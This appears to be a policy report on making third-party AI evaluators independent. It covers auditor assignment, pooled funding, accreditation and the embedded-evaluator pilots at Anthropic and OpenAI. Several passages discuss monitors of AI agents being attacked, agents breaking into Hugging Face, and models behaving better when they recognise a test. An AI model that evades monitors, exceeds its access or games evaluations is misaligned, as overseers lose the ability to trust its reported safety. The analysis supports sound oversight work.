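Much of the debate about who should hire and pay an evaluator relies on anecdotes. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that provides much better evidence, though it concerns factories. Gujarat already required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as an AI developer does today.

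The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and studied 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. They chose about half at random for a new system and left the others under the existing one. Random choice makes it unlikely that the two groups differed much at the start, so later differences are probably due to the new system. It had four parts:

- **Assignment:** the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
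- **Central payment:** auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- **Back-checks:** independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements at the factories.
- **Accuracy pay:** in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot from their chimneys, but the back-checks showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, as one would expect if auditors were making up passing results.

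Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more truthfully at the factories under the new system, so the false reports can't have come only from a lack of skill.

The factories' emissions also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations across the pollutants measured. If emissions followed a bell curve, this would move a typical factory from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. This average reduction was modest, but the worst polluters reduced their emissions the most. In 2015, the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors.

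The experiment can't show which part of the new system reduced false reports. Treatment factories got random assignment of auditors, central payment, a better fee and back-checks together, so any one of these might account for most of the effect, or they might work only in combination. The accuracy pay started a year later, but comparing the two years gives weaker evidence than comparing random groups, because auditors may also have learned from the first year that the back-checks were real. A legislator who adopted only central payment would have no good reason to expect an 80 per cent reduction in false reports.

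### What may not carry over to AI

The finding about incentives probably applies to AI, because evaluators who want repeat business have a reason to please the client whether they measure soot or an AI model's hacking ability. Other parts of the experiment depend on conditions that AI evaluation lacks.

The auditors in Gujarat used established equipment to measure a quantity with a legal limit. AI evaluators often disagree about what to measure, and neither the EU nor Illinois sets a maximum success rate for simulated break-ins. An honest evaluator with a bad test can still produce a misleading report, and assigning evaluators at random would not improve the test.

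Back-checks are also harder to interpret. Suppose a model succeeds in 45 per cent of 200 attempted break-ins. If a second team repeats the test with another 200 attempts, chance alone will make the two results differ by about 10 percentage points or more in one case out of twenty. A back-check could therefore expose an evaluator who reported 20 per cent instead of 45, but not one who reported 40. To detect the smaller change, the oversight body would need to run more attempts or review the original logs. It would also need the same model version and tools, which the developer may already have replaced.

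Even so, an oversight body wouldn't have to repeat every result. Suppose an evaluator reports 40 results in a year and falsifies five. If the body repeats eight results chosen at random, it has a 69 per cent chance of picking at least one of the false ones. An evaluator that could lose its licence would probably not take that risk.

Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and many auditors, so a factory could not easily predict which auditor would come. If only three organisations can test for biological weapons risks, an AI developer has a good idea in advance. Gujarat's regulator could order a factory to close, which gave its owner a strong reason to clean up once auditors reported honestly. A developer in Illinois can redact the audit report before officials see it, and faces only a modest fine. More truthful reports might therefore change developers' behaviour less than they changed the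 factories'.

### What failed in other industries

Conflicts of interest have also damaged outside evaluation in larger and richer industries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Kalkar and colleagues recount that a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The agencies had government designation, but this did not protect investors from the effects of shopping around.

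The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 increased supervision of the agencies but left the main conflict in place, because issuers still generally choose and pay their agencies. The US Senate had voted for a board that would assign an agency to each new security of this kind, but the final Act instead required a study of the idea.

Financial auditing provides another example. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there. An unfavourable audit would have put both sums at risk. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors' work and can punish them.

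Brundage et al. and Kalkar et al. both treat the PCAOB as a model for AI. It is a good precedent for supervising evaluators and making companies pay for that supervision, since the law requires public companies and broker-dealers to fund it. It is a weaker precedent for a fund that pays evaluators, because American companies still choose their auditors and pay them directly.

The medical device industry shows that an evaluator can miss fraud if it examines paperwork but not the product. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty under the rules at the time to make unannounced visits or examine the devices, although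 they had to act on signs of a problem. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation now requires unannounced visits at least once every five years, with tests of samples, but manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers.

An AI audit limited to documents has a similar weakness. A developer could show the Illinois auditor a complete set of test records from one version of a model and release a slightly different one. The auditor could guard against this by choosing logs at random and comparing them with the released version. Brundage and colleagues propose random sampling of logs for audits at the highest levels of assurance, but it would also be useful at much lower levels, because it costs little and developers can't easily prepare for it.

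The EU's Digital Services Act has more precise independence rules than its AI Code. The largest online platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. Under Article 37, the auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it. A platform may not keep the same auditor for more than ten consecutive years. AI legislators could copy these rules, though ten years is a long time in AI. A developer that released a model every two months would release 60 before it had to change auditors. The Act also lets each platform choose its auditor, so a platform could shop for a lenient one.

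### Separating the payer from the evaluator

The remedy closest to the Gujarat experiment is the pooled fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose. The law would require AI companies to pay fees into the fund, and a separate administrator would select, assign and pay the evaluators. Neither companies nor evaluators would help govern the fund. A public body would approve the budget and the fees, and companies would pay more for larger or more complex evaluations.

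Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. The reserve may be the most valuable part of the plan, because repeating some of the evaluator's tests would give it a reason to work hard. An evaluator with a guaranteed fee and no need to please the client has less reason to be lenient, but it also has less reason to put in effort.

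A compulsory fee has a precedent in medicine. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, and they can't take an application to a friendlier agency. A voluntary fund is less secure. Meta set up a trust with an initial $130 million over six years to pay for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on its platforms. As Kalkar and colleagues point out, the board still relies on Meta to add money later.

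Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a voluntary version for AI. Frontier companies would pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, and the Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the first capital. The fund could start without legislation, and would give evaluators an alternative to philanthropic grants, which are unpredictable and too small for the growing demand. But the Forum is the developers' own industry body. Evaluators could still depend on the companies they assess unless someone else chose the evaluators and the companies committed several years of funding in advance.

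Assigning evaluators has drawbacks even in a well-designed fund. A new evaluator may need weeks to learn how a developer's systems work, and each change of evaluator exposes the developer's secrets to another group of people. Three-year assignments would reduce both problems, provided that the developer had no say in what the evaluator did next. Developers should be able to object to an evaluator for a stated reason, such as work for a direct competitor, but not to keep objecting until they get the one they want.

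British financial regulation offers a simpler arrangement for companies that only run agents. The Financial Conduct Authority can require a firm to pay for a review by an outside expert, and can either appoint the expert itself or let the firm do so. A supervisor with this power could order a review of the payment processor's agents after a near miss, without first setting up a fund for the whole economy. If the supervisor appointed the reviewer, the processor couldn't choose a lenient one.

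Brundage and colleagues want progress on alternatives to direct payment by the end of 2026, before the industry grows much further. The timing matters because evaluators that have built their business on direct contracts will have a reason to defend them.

### Accreditation and California's new laws

A fund needs a way to tell which evaluators are good enough to assign. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposes an EU body, modelled partly on the PCAOB, that would set standards for third-party evaluators, approve them and periodically review their fitness. The body would also audit the methods and results of evaluations by providers, outside evaluators and the AI Office. Including the AI Office is sensible, because a government's tests can also be wrong.

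Kalkar and colleagues describe how such a body could check the quality of evaluations. It would examine a random sample, the most consequential evaluations, and any that drew credible complaints. Individual evaluators would take proficiency tests, some of them hidden among routine work, as happens in some forensic laboratories. For example, an examiner could slip in a model with a known flaw and see whether the evaluator found it. After serious or repeated failures, an evaluator would receive no new assignments and could lose its approval. The body would not conduct evaluations itself, because it would then be supervising its own competitors.

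Nobody yet knows which tests work well enough to require. If an accrediting body approved a fixed list of methods in 2027, evaluators might still be using them in 2030 on models that behave very differently. Kalkar and colleagues would start with things a body can check now, such as expertise and documented quality control, and add approved methods as the science improves. Strict approval at this stage would therefore show more about an evaluator's staff and procedures than about whether its results are right.

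California has begun building a system of this kind. SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets organisations apply to the state's Government Operations Agency to be designated as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Applicants must demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods" (statute quoted in Kalkar and colleagues). Organisations that want to act as IVOs need the designation by 2028. AB 1405, a companion law, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

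Neither step obliges a developer, or a company that runs agents, to get an IVO's evaluation. Illinois requires audits but, unlike SB 813, doesn't provide for designating anyone to do them. The two laws could complement each other, since a developer looking for an Illinois auditor in 2028 might well start with California's list. But an organisation that California designates to evaluate models may have little experience in auditing a company's controls, and Illinois doesn't require its auditors to have a designation.

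Designation helps buyers who can't judge an evaluator's skill themselves. It does less to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator, as the rating agencies showed. If California designates ten IVOs and a developer can choose among them, the most lenient has an advantage. The state could counter this by publishing how often each IVO reports serious problems and by repeating some of the tests. A low rate would not prove leniency, because an IVO might simply have careful clients, but the state could use it to decide which IVOs to examine first.

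### The danger of too few evaluators

Each additional independence rule excludes some evaluators from an already small field. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects the statute's requirements to shrink the pool of qualified auditors significantly in the short term. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. The law firm advises developers to start looking for auditors now and to consider firms from related fields such as cybersecurity auditing.

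Medical devices show that this danger is real. After the implant scandal, the EU required certifiers to qualify again under stricter rules, and too few did so in time to handle the work. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for many existing devices to 2027 or 2028, partly because it feared shortages of devices that hospitals needed. A strict rule that governments have to suspend may protect people less than a milder one they can enforce from the start.

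This argument has limits, because most conflicts concern only one company. A former OpenAI engineer who is barred from evaluating OpenAI's models can still evaluate Google's. If 300 people are qualified to test frontier models and each developer has ties to a fifth of them, 240 are still available to any one developer. The shortage is much worse in narrow specialities. If only 12 people can test how much a model helps with biological weapons and the developer has ties to seven, the remaining five might make up a single team, which could not serve two developers planning releases in the same month.

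This suggests applying the strictest rules to the people who decide what an evaluation concludes, and more flexible ones to rare specialists. Brundage and colleagues take this approach, proposing that recent employees of AI companies could do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors instead of leading an audit. They also want any exception to be justified and prominently disclosed. Exceptions should also have an end date, since a company that benefits from one has little reason to help train replacements.

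Some rules hardly reduce the pool of evaluators. A ban on fees that depend on the result excludes no qualified person, and neither does letting someone other than the developer choose the evaluator. Central assignment could even make better use of a small pool, because an administrator can schedule scarce biologists across developers, whereas developers that compete for them may book more time than they need. Cooling-off periods and bans on shareholding exclude more people, particularly former employees of private companies, who often can't sell their shares quickly.

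The shortage is also mostly a problem for frontier models. Testing a payment agent requires people who understand fraud, accounting software and hidden instructions in documents, and many more people have those skills than can test models for biological weapons risks. With thousands of possible clients, an evaluator of payment agents could easily keep each one below 10 per cent of its revenue. Legislators could therefore require strict independence for such deployments sooner than for the leading developers.

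## Case reports: what outside evaluators of AI companies found, and what limited them

A few AI companies already let outsiders examine their models and safeguards, and some of these evaluators have published their results. Their reports are direct evidence of what an evaluator can do with a given amount of time and access. However, they cover only companies that volunteered, and until recently OpenAI and Anthropic could usually stop an evaluator from publishing.

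### Four evaluations

In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI cannot recall such a model, and criminals can retrain it, so a mistake in the safety assessment would be permanent. Before the release, OpenAI retrained a version to be as dangerous as possible and tested whether it reached what OpenAI classes as "High" ability in biology or hacking. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company asked outsiders to review this work rather than repeat it because few organisations apart from the big developers could run such experiments.

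The reviewers spent several weeks on records of the tests and details of the retraining, then sent OpenAI their recommendations. OpenAI changed the retraining process in response. It also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The outside review improved the test before an irreversible decision. But the reviewers could judge only what OpenAI showed them and had no experiments of their own to compare it with.

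A 2026 evaluation of Anthropic tested safeguards instead of a model. Anthropic uses AI agents for its own work and has software that monitors them for harmful actions. METR reports that it spent three weeks attacking this monitoring and security software and discovered several novel vulnerabilities. Only one METR staff member did the work, and three weeks is less than the 20 business days that the Code describes as appropriate for most model tests. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of an outsider finding something that insiders had missed. However, the number of vulnerabilities is little indication of how serious they were, and the attack covered only part of the software.

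The other two evaluations concern Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company sets out how dangerous it believes its models are. One question in these reports is whether AI could speed up AI research so much that people lose control of the process. For its review of the February 2026 report, METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR also got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) published its original review together with the updated one, and expected Anthropic to make the revisions to the public report that the updated review anticipated. The exchange probably improved the report, although Anthropic might have made some of the changes anyway.

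METR had much more access when it reviewed the same part of the August report, including a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

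The disagreement was largely about wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the public report as saying that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that research was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

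Anthropic's staff had already noted the doubt in their private report, and METR's contribution was to make it public. An evaluator can be useful without discovering a flaw if the developer's public statements are more confident than its private ones. With even a small safety margin, like those in the Code, a figure of 1.97 would have counted as crossing a threshold of 2.

A second review of the August report shows how much less an evaluator can do with documents alone. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms and saw only the internal report. They called their review relatively lightweight. Evaluators who see only a report can judge whether its conclusion follows from its evidence, but not whether the evidence is accurate. For example, if they read that the monitors caught 98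 of 100 planted attacks, they cannot tell whether the attacks were too easy.

### Estimating how much outsiders add

These cases show that outsiders sometimes find flaws that a competent company has missed, but not how often. Companies choose which systems to open to evaluators, evaluators choose what to write up, and a review that found nothing may attract little attention. METR also took part in all four evaluations, so the results may depend on the skill of one unusually experienced organisation.

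The decision rule for requiring an evaluation depends on q, the added chance that an outsider finds a serious flaw and the company fixes it. A fairly simple way to estimate the first part is to compare what two teams find independently. Suppose a company's own team finds 20 flaws in its monitoring software. An outside team, which hasn't seen the list, finds 15, and 10 flaws are on both lists. The outsiders found half of the 20 flaws the company's team found. If they are equally good at finding the rest, their 15 are about half of all the flaws, so there are about 30. The company's team therefore missed about 10 flaws, and the outsiders found 5 of them.

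Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that the two teams search independently, which is doubtful when they have similar training and tools. If both look in the same places, the lists overlap too much, the estimated total is too low, and the outsiders seem to have found a larger share of the missed flaws than they did. Still, companies could publish such counts without describing the flaws, and a legislator could learn more from them than from ten more success stories.

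Even a good estimate based on companies that volunteer for evaluation might not apply to companies that the law compels. A mandate may be more useful for reluctant companies because they have invested less in safety and have more flaws to find. But they may also answer questions slowly and hand over as little as the law allows, which would make the mandate less useful, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

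### How much confidence an evaluation can support

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. Deeper audits need more kinds of non-public information, which can include model internals, training processes, records of computing use and governance, and staff interviews.

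Suppose a developer claims that its software monitors every action of the agents it uses internally. The examples below illustrate what an auditor might do and conclude at each level.

| Level | What the auditor might do | What the auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Test the monitor on a system that the company provides | The monitor works on this system, if the company's description of it is accurate |
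| AAL-2 | Also read internal records, interview staff and check how the company responds to alarms | The company appears to run its monitoring as it claims |
| AAL-3 | Also trace agents across the company's systems and verify most of what staff report | An important gap in the monitoring is unlikely |
| AAL-4 | Also verify that no agents, logs or computers are missing from the records | The company is not deceiving the auditor about anything important |

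In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a baseline for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's review of Anthropic's August report used private data and seems closer to AAL-2 than most earlier evaluations, unlike the review that relied only on the internal report.

Brundage and colleagues hold that the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Computing power illustrates the technical difficulty. If a developer performs 10²⁷ operations a month and an auditor accounts for 97 per cent of them, the remaining 3 × 10²⁵ are enough to train a secret model above the EU threshold. To rule that out, the auditor would need records that the company can't alter, and a way to check them without seeing every trade secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could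 summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly, but the auditor would then have to trust that AI as well.

Few evaluators have the staff to follow a whole company continuously, and few companies would currently let them. Brundage and colleagues want companies, governments and philanthropists to pay for research and early trials. Until those succeed, auditors could not comply with a law that required them to rule out deception.

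### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. The idea is that an embedded evaluator can watch a model develop, talk to the engineers and see how the company responds to a warning. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this kind of access. It was published by Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. The Hugging Face incident arose long before the model was finished, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

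In a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that it gave evaluators early versions of its o3 model as well as the launch candidate. In a pilot, METR assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between mid-February and mid-March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies provided access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning. No single company could have compared all four in this way, and without such a comparison, problems that several companies share are easy to miss.

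Anthropic gave six METR employees access to internal tools, company equipment and a place to work. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require some redactions but, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported, cannot veto what METR publishes. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

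A month later, OpenAI named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They have narrower tasks:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Conditions on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
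| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | The same, with an extra rule for what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | The same, and no results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish findings |

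The terms for outside evaluators are better than they were a year earlier. The contract excerpts OpenAI published in November 2025 required evaluators to get its written approval before publishing anything, and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Anthropic still had a veto over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

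Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most detailed terms. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, controls the content of its report and can disclose which requests for access OpenAI declined. The complete version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, so if it found that one had deceived its testers, the committee would be told and the public would not. This is a serious restriction because Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and the incidents of 2026 arose largely from models that OpenAI had not released.

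Apollo's agreement has a different gap. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a condition that Apollo can use information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. Apollo could check the logs, but without access to them, it would need OpenAI to confirm an embarrassing fact. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

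Delaying publication is reasonable for only some findings. If an evaluator discovers a way to switch off a monitor, publishing it the same day would help attackers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors therefore include time to fix problems first. But if an evaluator finds that a company overstated its safety, there is nothing to repair, and a delay could keep the finding from the public until after the release it concerns. A fixed limit on the delay, like the Code's 30 business days for research after release, would help with both kinds of finding.

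Pay differs between evaluators. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment that never depends on the result. Some decline it, including Transluce for this pilot, though OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding such work. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it has a commercial reason to hope that the models it evaluates are safe to sell.

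### Who sets the terms

Critics object that the companies still decide what evaluators see. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, notes that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which may deter employees from reporting problems privately.

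The evaluators have said much the same. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo complained in December that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", as quoted in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a much broader plan, in which a team of six would spend four months on training, testing and internal use. Evidence from one part of one model's training could hardly settle whether a company's models misbehave in daily use.

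OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. An OpenAI employee said the access covers the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims. The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with a pilot, but it does not explain the ban on reporting about internal models, which OpenAI could lift without waiting for a standard.

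Anthropic's arrangement is broader, but it too has critics. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The point about authority is the strongest, because it would apply even to an evaluator with no such ties. Because the agreement is voluntary, Anthropic can end it if it dislikes the findings, an option a bank does not have with its examiners.

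Anthropic says that embedded evaluators make its accountability easier to verify but don't replace it. METR's November review supports this to some extent, because METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, and a company that wanted only praise would have avoided that review. But the disagreement had little effect on Anthropic, since both sides agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. The arrangement would face a harder test if evaluators found something that should stop a profitable release, and a legal right of access would matter most then.

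Redactions also limit what readers can check. Brinsa complains that the public got METR's verdict on Anthropic's research speed without the evidence. METR was allowed to disclose whether its conclusions depended on redacted material, so readers know when to be cautious, but they still have to trust METR. Giving a regulator the full version would be a better compromise than publishing trade secrets, if the regulator had staff who could understand it.

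### Time, tests and secrets

Short deadlines affect the quality of a test as well as its size. OpenAI notes that an agent's results depend partly on the tools around it. An evaluator with three weeks may spend one of them getting those tools to work, and may then underestimate what a criminal could achieve in six months. Transluce's six weeks began in early December, so they include Christmas and New Year.

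Some claims would take too long to check by hand before any realistic deadline. Apollo wants to assess whether models have tried to undermine their safeguards during internal use. If this happens in one agent session in a million, a team that reads 5,000 randomly chosen sessions has about a 0.5 per cent chance of finding a case. The team needs software to search all the sessions and must test it by planting examples. OpenAI would have to provide the records and computing power for both.

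Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI confirmed that models behave differently when they know they are being tested. Suppose a payment agent pays 10 per cent of forged invoices in real use but only 1 per cent when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80 per cent of tests. An evaluator would measure a rate of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 per cent, less than a third of the real-use rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make the wrong estimate look more precise.

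Apollo argues that evaluators therefore need access to a model's internals. A model processes text as lists of numbers, and researchers can look for a pattern in those numbers that appears when the text resembles a test. They can then weaken the pattern and repeat the test. If the agent then pays many more forged invoices, its original score was probably too good.

This method can mislead in two ways. The pattern may represent something else, such as suspicion of fraud, and weakening it could make any agent careless. Researchers can check for the second problem by weakening an unrelated pattern by the same amount and comparing the results. All of this work requires either the model's weights or tools that let researchers change the model while it runs, and most outside evaluators have had neither.

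Such access creates a security risk, because a thief who obtained the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Companies respond by having evaluators work on company premises and equipment. OpenAI also approves each Transluce employee in advance and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening is sensible, but the company could also use it to keep out a known critic. Requiring the company to explain rejections to the board's safety committee would make that harder.

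Six evaluators on company laptops add little risk, since a whole workforce already has access. EconoTimes, citing the Financial Times, also reported in December that the systems of Anthropic and OpenAI were already highly vulnerable to state hackers. An evaluator that works for several developers is a more attractive target, because one break-in could expose the secrets of all of them. METR, which now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, would be an example. Keeping sensitive material on each developer's own systems reduces this danger, but it also lets the developer cut off access more easily.

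A shortage of staff may be the tightest limit. If twelve developers each had a permanent team of six from each of two evaluators, they would need 144 people, a large share of the few hundred specialists in the field. The $2 billion from Anthropic and Accenture over five years could ease the shortage over time. It comes to $400 million a year, enough for about 800 people at $500,000 each, including equipment and computing. But people with the necessary experience mostly work for AI companies, and a new graduate will not be ready to lead an evaluation next year. In the meantime, each additional embedded team will probably take experienced people away from testing other models.
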